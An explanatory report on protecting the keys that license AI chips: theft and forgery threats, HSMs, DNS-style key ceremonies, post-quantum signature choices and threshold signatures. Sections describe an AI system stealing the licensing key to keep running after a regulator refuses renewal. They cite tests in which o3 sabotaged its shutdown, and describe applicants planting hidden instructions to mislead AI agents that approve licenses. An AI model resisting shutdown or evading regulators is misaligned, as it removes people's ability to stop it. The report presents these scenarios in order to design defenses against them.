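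A stolen key is a weak deterrent because deterrence works best when both sides know about the threat and neither can remove it. The theft is secret, and the victim can remove the threat by re-keying. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that covertly defeats the controls on its own chips while everyone else's remain in force. Other states might take drastic action to prevent that, and the possibility alone might keep them from joining an agreement.

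Aarne and Petrie's model of an arms race can illustrate the effect of a stolen key. Suppose a state values the present balance of power at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe at zero. If breaking the agreement first gives it a 75 percent chance of winning, its expected payoff is 1.125, which is better than keeping the agreement. An 11 percent risk of catastrophe from the race would cancel that advantage, close to the 10 percent that Aarne and Petrie report. If a secretly stolen key raised the chance of winning to 90 percent, the risk of catastrophe would have to reach 26 percent to deter the state. These values are invented, but in this model a higher chance of winning always raises the risk needed for deterrence.

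Disabling equipment at the start of an invasion has a precedent. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite service and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems. Ukraine's military used the service, but the attack also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Western governments blamed Russia. The attackers sent the commands through a system built to manage the modems. Forged stop orders would similarly go through a system built to manage chips.

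By contrast, no destructive attack followed the exposure of Volt Typhoon in 2023, even though the group had a reason to use its access before American defenders removed it. Fear of losing access was evidently not enough to prompt an attack in peacetime. Nobody knows whether the group would also hold back if war over Taiwan seemed likely within days.

In such a crisis, stop orders would give an advantage to whoever acted first, whereas an attack on a licensing service would cause a slower outage, leaving time to negotiate. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips accept a license from any one of several major states, so that no single state could stop another's chips. However, a thief could then target whichever state guarded its key worst. Under a mutual veto, where chips need approval from every bloc, an attacker who destroyed one bloc's key could stop everyone's chips.

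Mutual vulnerability also requires each side to depend on chips that the other can disable. If China moves to domestic processors, a stolen American disablement key would mainly threaten the United States and its allies, and China would have little to fear from retaliation in kind.

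## What would criminals or an AI system do with the keys?

Criminals would probably do better by quietly selling forged licenses than by threatening a shutdown. An AI system might use forged licenses to keep running after a regulator had refused permission. Both claims are based on calculation and on how people and AI systems have behaved in other situations.

### Selling licenses or threatening a shutdown

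The customers for forged licenses would be people holding smuggled chips. At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 that runs all year does about $24,000 worth of work. A seller who charged 5 percent of that, or $1,200, for each of 100,000 chips would earn $120 million a year. That is about a seventh of what all ransomware groups received in 2025, which Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put at about $820 million.

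Buyers could test a sample license on a chip before paying, to see whether it starts. The seller would want to keep the key and sell only licenses, since a customer with a copy of the key could sell licenses for less.

Few criminals could afford to attack a well-guarded key. The $1 billion project in Petrie's threat model would cost more than all ransomware groups took in that year. Most criminals would need careless guards or an insider they could bribe cheaply. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customer records, then demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused to pay and offered a $20 million reward for information about the criminals.

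To extort money by shutting down chips, criminals would need a disablement key, a firmware-signing key or a way to block the signing service. A licensing key would not be enough. A shutdown could do enormous damage. Marks & Spencer, a British retailer hit by ransomware in April 2025, expected to lose about £300 million in profit. A cyberattack that September stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, put the cost to the economy at £1.9 billion. Stopping a million H100s for a month would lose slightly less than that in rental value. But criminals collect only a small part of the damage they cause. The largest publicly known ransom, from 2024, was $75 million.

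A thief with only the licensing key could threaten to publish it, but a regulator would gain little by paying. PowerSchool, an American maker of school software, paid a ransom after a theft of student data in December 2024. In May 2025 criminals used the same data to extort individual school districts. A regulator couldn't be sure a thief had deleted every copy of the key, so it would have to re-key the chips even if it paid, and the ransom would at best give it more time to do so.

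Selling licenses is also easier to keep secret than extortion. An extortionist has to announce the theft, which starts a police investigation and lets the key's owner know which key to replace. A license seller's customers want secrecy as much as the seller does, and no lawful owner loses anything that would prompt a complaint. Secrecy gets harder to keep as the business grows, because any customer might inform on the seller and any new one might be an undercover investigator.

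### AI as a tool for human thieves

By late 2026, AI had made ordinary break-ins faster and cheaper. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the techniques were not new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

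The FBI then warned on December 5 of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The warning focuses on ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for testing defenses, which attackers were misusing within weeks of its release in July. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), ARTEX automates the steps from scouting a network to stealing data, but people still choose the targets and supervise. The FBI did not give the number of incidents.

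Attackers also have more flaws to choose from. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, but that share has held steady as the total doubled, so the number exploited has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. Repairs have lagged. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws, which shows 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers.

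Automated attacks would probably affect key holders mainly by leaving them less time to react. The intruder at DigiNotar took 23 days to get from the first web server to the first false certificate, and an automated attacker might take far fewer. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI therefore wants organizations to contain attacks automatically.

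Automatically disconnecting a licensing service when an alarm goes off would eventually stop lawful chips, because they couldn't renew their licenses. If the service were disconnected for a day, the owners of a million H100s would lose about $49 million in rental value with half-day licenses, but $4.7 million with seven-day licenses. An attacker who couldn't reach the key might set off the alarm to cause these losses. Longer licenses reduce the losses, which makes it easier for a regulator to disconnect the service first and investigate afterward.

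### AI agents inside the signing organization

An organization that signs licenses might use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to read applications, check them against ownership records and answer customers. Someone could then submit documents that mislead the agent or contain hidden instructions for it, and obtain licenses without stealing the key. An agent might also wrongly approve an application without being manipulated. In both cases, the signing machine would issue a genuine license to the wrong owner, much as DigiNotar's machines signed false certificates.

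AIAIAI.FYI's *FBI lists 102 IP addresses tied to AI-driven attacks* (2026) recommends requiring human approval before internal AI tools that handle emails, invoices or support tickets take sensitive actions. It also recommends replacing permanent machine passwords with short-lived ones that permit only specific actions. Nobody could review the two billion signatures a day in Petrie's example, but officials could approve each change to a list of customers and their chips, and simple software could sign renewals for anything on the list. If the average customer had 10,000 chips, a million chips would belong to 100 customers. An agent that could propose changes but not approve or sign them would have little power to misuse.

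The chip maker has a similar problem if AI agents write or test its firmware. An agent could introduce a backdoor that reviewers miss, just as a corrupt employee could. But copies of one AI model might be working on many parts of the firmware at once.

### An AI system that steals the key for itself

Chip licensing is partly meant to restrain AI systems that their developers can't control. Petrie gives the example of a leading laboratory finding that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems capable of making bioweapons. A regulator could then stop renewing licenses. But those systems would have the strongest reason to get the key, since a forged license would let them keep running or start up idle chips. The safeguard therefore works only if it is in place, with its key secure, before such a system can steal the key.

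It is uncertain whether an AI system would try to steal the keys. In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of math problems and warned it that its computer would shut down before it finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when instructed to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the model complied once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the problems, which suggests confusion about the task more than self-preservation. These tests involved an older model and a simple script, so they are weak evidence about whether a 2026 system would plan a theft.

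An AI system with such a plan might have easier options at first. Renting 10,000 H100s for a week costs about $4.6 million at the October price, and chips that need no license would remain in use for years. The key would become more valuable as licensing covered more of the world's chips and cloud companies began to check their customers.

The key also wouldn't give the AI system control of any hardware. Someone would still have to own the chips, power them and let the software run. A forged license would keep a regulator from stopping the chips remotely, but people in the data center could still cut the power, unless the system had deceived them or they were helping it.

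Nonces hinder an AI thief less than a human one. A human seller's signing service leaves a trail, but an AI system that had copied the key could sign requests on the same computers it was unlocking.

The nonce design also makes the licensing key easier to steal, because the key has to be on a connected machine. An AI system acts through networks, so the best protection against it is a key that can only be used in person. Numbered licenses allow this because officials can sign them in batches on an offline machine, but Petrie's 2024 version of that design is weaker against physical attacks on the chip. A regulator that feared AI systems more than smugglers might reasonably prefer numbered licenses. With either design, the regulator should not let an AI model run its signing service if licensing might one day have to stop that model.

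### Calculating a key instead of stealing it

Vaults and guards would not stop someone who could calculate the private key from the public key. Splitting the private key among several holders would not help either, because the public key stays the same. A trust anchor in mask ROM has to withstand such calculations for as long as the chip is in use.

AI has already helped to break one kind of key, RSA. RSA signatures are secure only while nobody can find the two primes whose product is the public key. The public factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on September 3, 2026, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on September 19. Their AI agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines, so the advance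 came from engineering rather than new mathematics. By the standard estimate for this method, a 1,024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit key about 35 billion times as hard.

The factoring record does not threaten the ECDSA signatures in Petrie's designs, because the method doesn't help anyone find the private key *d* from the public key *Q* = *dG*. On a 256-bit curve, the best published general attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. The record also doesn't affect post-quantum signatures, which cryptographers based on other mathematical problems to resist quantum computers.

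A newer discovery does seem to threaten ECDSA. On December 2, NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, but it did not say which algorithms were affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the agency's list of algorithms to look for includes 256-bit elliptic curves but not 384-bit curves or RSA. He concluded that the 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, one of the most widely used of these curves, was broken. However, cryptographers also use "broken" for weaknesses that may be far from practical to exploit.

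Other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, as Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. But on December 8 The New York Times reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had found a weakness in a version of elliptic curve cryptography, and that attackers could exploit it without a quantum computer, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026). The weakness is therefore probably real, but nobody has published how much work an attack would take.

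US agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda suggests this could mean that an attack is possible but very expensive. A governance key would justify that expense, even if an ordinary website would not. Spending $100 million to calculate one licensing key would make sense if the key restored the use of $14 billion worth of smuggled chips. Giving each batch of chips its own key would help more against this attack than against theft, because an attacker would have to repeat the calculation for each key, unless much of the work carried over.

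Chips also take years to design and then stay in use for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading AI chips would take one to four years. If the chips then stay in use for five years, a trust anchor chosen in December 2026 would have to remain secure until some time between 2032 and 2035. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the US government has until 2030 to complete its move to post-quantum cryptography, and new national security purchases must use it from January 1, 2027. The NSA advises buyers to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware trust anchors because they may be impossible to update later.

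| Signature scheme | What an attacker must do | Signature size | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 3,072 bits | Factor a large number | 384 bytes | Stopgap; a quantum computer could break it |
| ECDSA, 256-bit curve | Find *d* from *Q* | 64 bytes | Probably weakened, details secret |
| ECDSA, 384-bit curve | Find *d* from *Q* | 96 bytes | Stopgap; a quantum computer could break it |
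| ML-DSA-87 | Solve a problem about lattices, regular grids in many dimensions | 4,627 bytes | No practical attack known |
| LMS | Reverse a hash function | Usually 1.5 to 3 kilobytes | No practical attack known; each key can sign only a limited number of times |

There is some doubt about the post-quantum schemes too. On November 30, Anthropic published an AI-discovered method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers found the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic still said it was "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, expects AI to keep forcing changes in cryptography, as Nolan (2026) reports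 in *‘This isn’t over’*.

LMS looks like the safest choice for firmware-signing keys, because it relies only on a hash function and because a chip maker signs few releases. It is less suited to licensing, because the largest single LMS key in the standard can make about 33.5 million signatures, which a service signing 23,000 a second would use up in 24 minutes. Chaining keys together raises the limit, but the service must never use the same one-time part of a key twice, or an attacker may be able to forge signatures.

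ML-DSA has no such limit, but its signatures are about 70 times as large as ECDSA's. The licensing service would need to send about 107 megabytes a second, which is manageable. Space on the chip is a bigger problem. If each of 10,000 security blocks kept a whole ML-DSA-87 signature in ordinary on-chip memory, that memory alone would use nearly 3 percent of the transistors on an H100-sized chip, compared with half a percent for the entire ECDSA design. Using a thousand blocks would cut the memory's share to about 0.3 percent.

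Petrie proposes using a mix of security blocks, including some that are quantum-resistant. If half the blocks on a chip used ECDSA and half used ML-DSA, someone who could forge only ECDSA signatures could not get the ML-DSA blocks to work. But the regulator would then have to keep two keys available, and destroying either one would stop every chip.

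## What do hardware security modules protect, and what do they leave open?

A hardware security module (HSM) makes a signing key very hard to copy, but it normally signs whatever an authorized computer sends it. An intruder who controls that computer can obtain forged licenses while the key stays inside the device. In his 2025 paper, Petrie recommends certified HSMs to protect the licensing key from theft and deletion, but he does not describe how a regulator should connect them to the rest of the service. Banks, phone companies and internet bodies have long used HSMs, so there is real evidence of how the devices work and fail, but their suitability for chip licensing is a matter of calculation.

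### How an HSM handles a key

An HSM is a small computer in a tamper-resistant case, sold as an expansion card, a network appliance or a USB device. It generates the signing key with its own random number generator and signs messages inside the case. A server sends in a message and gets back a signature, so a thief who copies everything on the server still doesn't have the key.

CalyxOS, a project that makes a version of Android, explained its move to HSMs in February 2026. Anyone who copies a key file can make valid signatures indefinitely, and the owner can't find out how many copies exist. If an intruder could only use the key inside an HSM, the owner can stop them by cutting off access. This difference matters most for chips with a hardwired trust anchor. The regulator could keep using the same key after cutting off the intruder's access to the HSM, although any licenses the intruder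 had already obtained would still work.

Small HSMs have little storage. CalyxOS chose the YubiHSM 2, which couldn't hold all of the project's signing keys, so CalyxOS encrypts them with a "wrap key" and stores the encrypted copies elsewhere. The HSM holds the wrap key and decrypts each signing key internally when someone needs it. A regulator could protect the secrets of Petrie's shared-secret security blocks in the same way. At 32 bytes each, the secrets for a thousand blocks on each of a million chips would fill 32 gigabytes.

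An HSM can break, so its owner also needs a backup. CalyxOS set up a second HSM and split the wrap key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it.

HSM owners also depend on a product that the manufacturer may stop supporting. According to slides published by NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, the organization guarding the internet's root key abandoned a key it had generated in 2023 because the HSM model had reached the end of its life. It could abandon the key because nobody relied on it yet. A key hardwired into chips might have to outlast several HSM models, and each move to a new model would be an opportunity to copy the key.

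### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Buyers often judge HSMs by FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic devices. The standard, published by the US agency NIST, defines four levels of security. The testing company atsec (2019) summarizes the main differences between them.

| Level | Physical protection | Operator login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Separate roles only |
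| 2 | Opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | By role or by individual |
| 3 | Strong enclosure that detects and responds to opening | By individual |
| 4 | Tamper-detecting envelope, with defenses against abnormal conditions and induced faults | More than one proof of identity |

The certificate covers the device but not the servers that send it requests, and it does not guarantee that the device is secure. In its certification document for the Luna G7, a Level 3 HSM, Thales (2025) declines to promise that the product "will be resistant to all possible attacks".

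Testing is least settled for side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out a key from a device's timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. Levels 3 and 4 call for tests of defenses against these attacks. *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2021) set out draft revised criteria for NIST, which was still developing them in January 2025.

The security certifications for these modules also become outdated. Under NIST's schedule, US agencies may use devices certified under the older FIPS 140-2 standard only in existing systems after September 21, 2026, so a new federal licensing service would then need FIPS 140-3 devices.

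### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as website addresses into the numbers computers use to find each other. Computers around the world store the public half of its root key as a trust anchor, while ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, guards the private half. The root key signs only a second kind of key, which the American company Verisign uses for everyday signing.

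About every three months, ICANN staff use the root key at a "key ceremony", a scripted session in front of witnesses. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), by Verisign's Duane Wessels, describes the steps:

1. A month or two in advance, Verisign sends ICANN a file of the public keys it will use in the next quarter.
2. On the day, staff take an HSM and a laptop out of safes in locked rooms. The laptop starts from a DVD that nobody can rewrite.
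3. Trusted volunteers from outside the two organizations activate the HSM with smartcards.
4. The laptop displays a digest of Verisign's file as a list of words. A Verisign representative proves their identity and employment, then reads out the words from Verisign's own copy while everyone compares them with the screen.
5. If the words match, the administrator tells the program to sign. The result is nine sets of signatures, each for a slot of about ten days.
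6. Staff send the signatures to Verisign, which checks them and publishes each set when its slot begins.

The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root, requires three of seven volunteers to activate the HSM. Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the policy, so the protection comes from locking each card in its own deposit box and requiring three cardholders to be in the room. Each site keeps encrypted backups of the root key, and five of another seven volunteers are needed to rebuild the key that decrypts them.

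IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) gives the public recordings from three cameras, the annotated script and the signing logs for the ceremony on August 12, 2026, when staff also destroyed two old HSMs. The logs cover four signing runs, one for going ahead with a planned change of root key and three for delaying or reversing it. The change took place on October 11, with reports of problems on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry.

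Even carefully scripted ceremonies rarely go exactly to script. A volunteer wrote for LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, that ceremony 57 was the first in his two years with no exceptions to the script. CalyxOS bought its ceremony laptop from a randomly chosen store so that nobody could tamper with it in advance. But the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the project's scripts in *Calyx Institute HSM Provisioning Ceremony Scripts* (2026) and found that their checks after resetting an HSM could miss an administrator key planted by someone else, who could then have kept control of the device.

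The spoken words in step 4 prove only that ICANN has the file Verisign prepared. If an intruder had already put their own public key into that file at Verisign, the words would still match and the HSM would sign it.

### Forged licenses without a stolen key

Whoever operates CalyxOS's HSM can't extract the keys but, as CalyxOS acknowledges, "could sign arbitrary things with those keys". After seven years of running HSMs for banks' digital assets, Aumasson and Majeri (2024) warn in *Hardening HSMs for Banking-Grade Crypto Wallets* that someone who steals the login of the computer that calls the HSM can send it requests freely, because the device doesn't filter them. DigiNotar's intruder obtained false certificates in much the same way.

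An intruder on a licensing server could submit a smuggled chip's device ID with an ordinary allowance and receive a valid license, and the signature would not stand out among the thousands in the HSM's log.

A regulator can narrow this gap by moving some of the decision into the HSM, as Aumasson and Majeri recommend for bank transactions. In the simplest arrangement, a server sends the HSM a digest, and the HSM cannot check what the digest represents. A custom program inside the HSM could instead take the device ID, the license ID and the allowance, check each one, and build the license itself. It would refuse an enormous allowance, or a sudden jump in license ID that could lock a lawful owner's chip.

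The program should also check where the license is going. Officials could approve a list of permitted chips, and the HSM could refuse licenses for any chip that isn't on it. An intruder on the licensing server would then have to deceive or corrupt the people who approve the list. Aumasson and Majeri describe a comparable system in which administrators sign the rules, users approve requests with hardware tokens, and the HSM stores only the administrators' public keys.

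Aumasson and Majeri could pass only about 2 megabytes of data to an HSM, but a list of a million chips at 32 bytes each takes 32 megabytes. Their solution is a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Software calculates a digest of every entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until one top digest remains. To prove that a chip is on the list, the server supplies the neighboring digest at each level, and the HSM recalculates the top digest. For a million chips, the proof takes 20 digests, or 640 bytes. The HSM also needs a one-way counter, or an intruder could present last year's list, whose signatures are still valid.

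The list works well with numbered licenses, which identify a device. In Petrie's main nonce design, a request is just a random number that doesn't identify the chip, so an owner could pass off requests from smuggled chips as coming from permitted ones without breaking into the server. To prevent this, each chip would have to sign its requests with its attestation key, and the limit would be only as reliable as those keys.

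A limit on the rate of signing does little if it applies only to the whole service. If the HSM allowed 10 percent more than the ordinary load for a million chips, an intruder could use the margin to license 100,000 others, more than the roughly 80,000 in the Supermicro case. A limit per chip is much tighter. No chip can run for more than 24 hours a day, so the HSM could refuse to sign more than one license ahead for each chip. An intruder who controlled the server for a weekend would then get about one 6.6-day license per listed chip, while running a chip for five years would take 276.

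These limits require custom code, which can contain bugs that leak the key. Aumasson and Majeri also found that logging every message could freeze one HSM until someone switched it off and on. Cloud HSM services generally don't let customers run such code. The service also needs at least two HSMs in case one fails, and they must share a record of what they have signed so that an intruder can't use up a separate signing allowance on each.

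### When the HSM itself fails

Researchers have also broken HSMs and taken the keys. *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) describes an attack on an HSM card by the security team at Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets. The team assumed that an attacker already controlled the server containing the card but had no login for the card itself. They sent the HSM many malformed requests and found 14 flaws. One let them run their own code without logging in, and they used it to extract every key. Another weakness let them install firmware without a valid signature, including a backdoor that survived later updates.

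Their backdoor could also make the HSM's random numbers predictable. For an ECDSA licensing key, this would be as bad as theft, because an attacker who could predict the random number *k* could calculate the private key from a single license. A memo by CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, records a confirmation from Gemalto, which the British operation against SIM cards had also targeted. Ledger reports that the manufacturer fixed the flaws.

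An earlier flaw, from 2015, affected SafeNet HSMs. Firmware Security's *Hardware Security Module exploit research* quotes the flaw's discoverers, who explain that extracting keys required exactly the same access as using them. An intruder who could request forged signatures from those devices could therefore also have copied the key.

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security laboratory, published EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack on security chips made by Infineon. The running time of the chips' ECDSA software varied slightly with the secret nonce *k*, and an electromagnetic probe could detect the variation. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level certification evaluations. To exploit it, an attacker had to physically hold the device, open it, and use equipment costing roughly €10,000. The affected products included older YubiHSM 2 units,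 whose firmware owners can't update.

Attacks using flaws disclosed in December 2025 in several Entrust nShield network HSMs also began with physical access. Someone could open the outer case without leaving evidence on its tamper label and reach a debugging connector. The connector was part of the board that manages the case, not the module that holds the keys.

Guards and locked rooms are a good defense against EUCLEAK and the Entrust flaws but wouldn't stop an attack like Ledger's, which could start from a hacked server. Buying HSMs from two manufacturers would keep the service running if one model had to be withdrawn. But each HSM would hold the whole key, so a serious flaw in either could expose it.

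HSMs also don't help if the signature scheme is weak. In early 2026, ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* set out a move from RSA to ECDSA on P-256, one of the curves in doubt since the NSA's December warning.

### How busy would the key be?

The more often a service needs its key, the harder it is to keep that key offline. Petrie's nonce design needs about 23,000 signatures a second for a million chips, but issuing one license per chip per day would need only 12 a second.

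Judging by manufacturers' figures, either rate seems feasible. Thales advertises more than 20,000 elliptic-curve operations a second for its fastest Luna network HSMs. Yubico lists about 73 milliseconds for a 256-bit ECDSA signature on the YubiHSM 2, or about 14 signatures a second. The table shows what these speeds mean for a fleet of a million chips.

| What the service signs | Signatures a second | Restarting the fleet at 20,000 a second | Restarting the fleet at 14 a second |
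|---|---|---|---|
| Every block, twice a day | 23,000 | 14 hours | Over 2 years |
| Each chip, twice a day | 23 | 50 seconds | 20 hours |
| Each chip, once a day | 12 | 50 seconds | 20 hours |
| Each chip, every 6.6 days | 1.8 | 50 seconds | 20 hours |

Two fast HSMs could handle Petrie's ordinary load, though a regulator would want more to cover breakdowns and mass restarts. But even at 12 signatures a second, nobody could review each request.

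With numbered licenses, the key never has to be online. A quarter's supply for a million chips is about 14 million licenses of 6.6 days each, which one fast HSM could sign in 12 minutes. Officials could sign them at a ceremony, lock the key away and release the licenses week by week. An intruder who copied the whole stock would get at most three months of running time for each chip the licenses were issued for, and none for any other chip. New customers would have to wait for the next ceremony, unless officials held an extra one.

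### One signature for a thousand blocks

The nonce design can't use that method, because the random numbers don't exist in advance. A hash tree would still cut its signing load by a factor of a thousand. The chip's ordinary controller would collect the nonces from all its blocks, build a tree from them and send only the 32-byte top digest to the regulator. The regulator would sign the digest and return one signature. Each block would then check it as follows:

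1. The block calculates the digest of its own nonce.
2. It combines the result with the neighboring digests that the controller supplies, one for each level of the tree. A thousand blocks need ten levels, or 320 bytes of digests per block.
3. It checks the regulator's signature on the top digest against its trust anchor.
4. If the signature is valid, it adds a fixed allowance and discards the nonce.

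The controller doesn't need to be trustworthy, because it can't find a set of digests that connects a nonce outside the tree to the signed top digest. But the blocks must refuse any tree with more than ten levels, since ten levels hold up to 1,024 nonces, about one chip's worth. Otherwise an owner could put the nonces of a hundred smuggled chips into one deeper tree, and the regulator, who sees only the top digest, would license them all with a single signature.

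The tree would also make emergency deliveries smaller. A courier serving a site with 10,000 chips would carry out 320 kilobytes of requests instead of 160 megabytes of 16-byte nonces, and bring back 640 kilobytes of signatures instead of 640 megabytes.

This requires extra circuitry on the chip. A compact circuit for SHA-256, a common hash function, takes roughly 10,000 gates, about as many as Petrie's signature checker. If every block needed one, ten thousand blocks would take up about 1 percent of an H100-sized chip instead of half a percent. A tree for that many blocks would have 14 levels. Each block still has to check a full signature, so the tree doesn't solve the memory problem of large post-quantum signatures.

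The regulator could go further and combine the digests of a million chips into one larger tree, then sign once for the whole fleet. Officials could do this once or twice a day with an offline key, but one corrupted session could license every smuggled chip in the world. A chip that lost power would also have to wait for the next session, and the blocks would have to accept trees of about 30 levels.

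### An offline root and short-lived issuing keys

A less drastic way to keep the most important key offline is to copy the DNS arrangement. The chip's trust anchor would be the public half of an offline root key. At each ceremony, the root key would sign a certificate for a new issuing key, which would sign licenses on a connected machine until the next ceremony. The chip would check the root's signature on the certificate and then the issuing key's signature on the license, and the same circuit could do both checks.

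IANA scheduled four hours for key ceremony 62. With four such ceremonies a year, the root key would be out of its safe for 16 hours, or about 0.2 percent of the time, and would stay offline even then. An intruder on the licensing server could reach only the current issuing key.

In the DNS, signatures made with the root key are valid for at most 21 days. The computers that check them know the date, and their owners want to reject false answers. A smuggler wants the chip to accept forgeries and may control its clock, so if the certificate carried only an expiry date, one stolen issuing key might unlock offline chips indefinitely.

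With numbered licenses, the certificate could avoid this problem by limiting each issuing key to a range of license IDs. Suppose a chip has fuse memory for 100 licenses of 18 days each, enough for five years. Each quarterly issuing key could cover five IDs, say 66 to 70, with a separate schedule for each production batch. The chip already rejects used IDs, so someone who stole that key could run each chip for at most 90 days, whatever the date. Shutting chips off would take longer than with weekly licenses, but the chip would need no clock or extra fuses.

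Petrie's main nonce blocks have no lasting memory, so they couldn't enforce such a limit after a power cut. But he also describes a variant that builds each nonce from a block ID and a license counter stored in fuses. In that variant, an issuing key could cover a range of counter values, though daily licenses would use about 2,000 fuse bits per block.

Short-lived issuing keys also mean that chips would eventually stop working if officials couldn't meet to hold the ceremonies. In April 2020, early in the covid pandemic, the IANA policy gained an exception that lets staff sign further ahead in an emergency and lock up the extra signatures until they need them. A regulator could also prepare one or two spare certificates. A thief couldn't use a stolen certificate without the matching issuing key, which could be kept in a separate vault.

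The root key would still be a single point of failure. The DNS rule requires three of seven volunteers to be present to switch on an HSM, but every working HSM contains the complete key. A flaw like the ones Ledger found could let an attacker extract the key without any of the volunteers.

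## How far do threshold signatures remove the single point of failure?

When several holders share a governance key, stealing from one of them is not enough to forge a license. Sharing the key helps much less if all the holders have the same software flaw, or if someone tricks them into signing the same thing, and attackers have already succeeded in both ways. In his 2025 paper, Petrie recommends a quorum, where several independent parties must cooperate to use the licensing key. No AI chip is known to work this way, so the claims below about chips rest on published designs and calculation. The evidence of how split keys fail comes mostly from cryptocurrency businesses, which use them to guard large sums.

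### Splitting a number into shares

Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a secret number into *n* shares. Any *k* of them can be combined to recover the number, and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. When *k* is 2, each share is a point on a straight line, and it takes two points to determine the line.

Suppose the secret is 11, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Someone picks a random slope, say 7, which gives the line *y* = 11 + 7*x*. The three shares are the values of *y* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 18, 25 and 32, or 1, 8 and 15 modulo 17.

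Together, holders 1 and 2 can work out that the line rises by 7 from one to the other. Going back one step from holder 1 to *x* = 0 gives the secret, 1 − 7 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17. Holder 1 alone knows only that the line has height 1 at *x* = 1. For each of the 17 possible secrets, exactly one slope gives a line through that point, so holder 1 cannot rule out any of them. A threshold of three uses a parabola instead of a line. A real 256-bit key needs a modulus far larger than 17.

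### From shares to a signature

The simplest way to use the shares is to bring *k* of them together, rebuild the key and sign. CalyxOS and ICANN do something similar with their backups, which they seldom need. But each time the holders rebuild the key, one machine holds the whole key, and an intruder on that machine can copy it.

With a threshold signature, each holder calculates part of the signature from their own share of the key, and the parts combine into a single signature that passes the ordinary check, without the holders ever rebuilding the key. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes this as working "without combining the private/secret key in any single place".

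This is easiest with Schnorr signatures, which use addition and multiplication but no division by a secret. The main part of a Schnorr signature is *s* = *k* + *ed*, where *d* is the private key, *e* is a public digest and *k* is now a fresh random number, as in ECDSA. In the example above, the secret is twice holder 1's share minus holder 2's share. If *e* is 3, holder 1 calculates 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 and holder 2 calculates 3 × (−8) = −24, or 10 modulo 17. The sum is 16, which equals 3 × 11 modulo 17, although neither holder has seen the secret, 11. Each holder adds their own random number before sending the result, to hide their share. In FROST, the best-known scheme of this kind, each holder uses two random numbers, because simpler versions are open to an attack that mixes values from many signing sessions.

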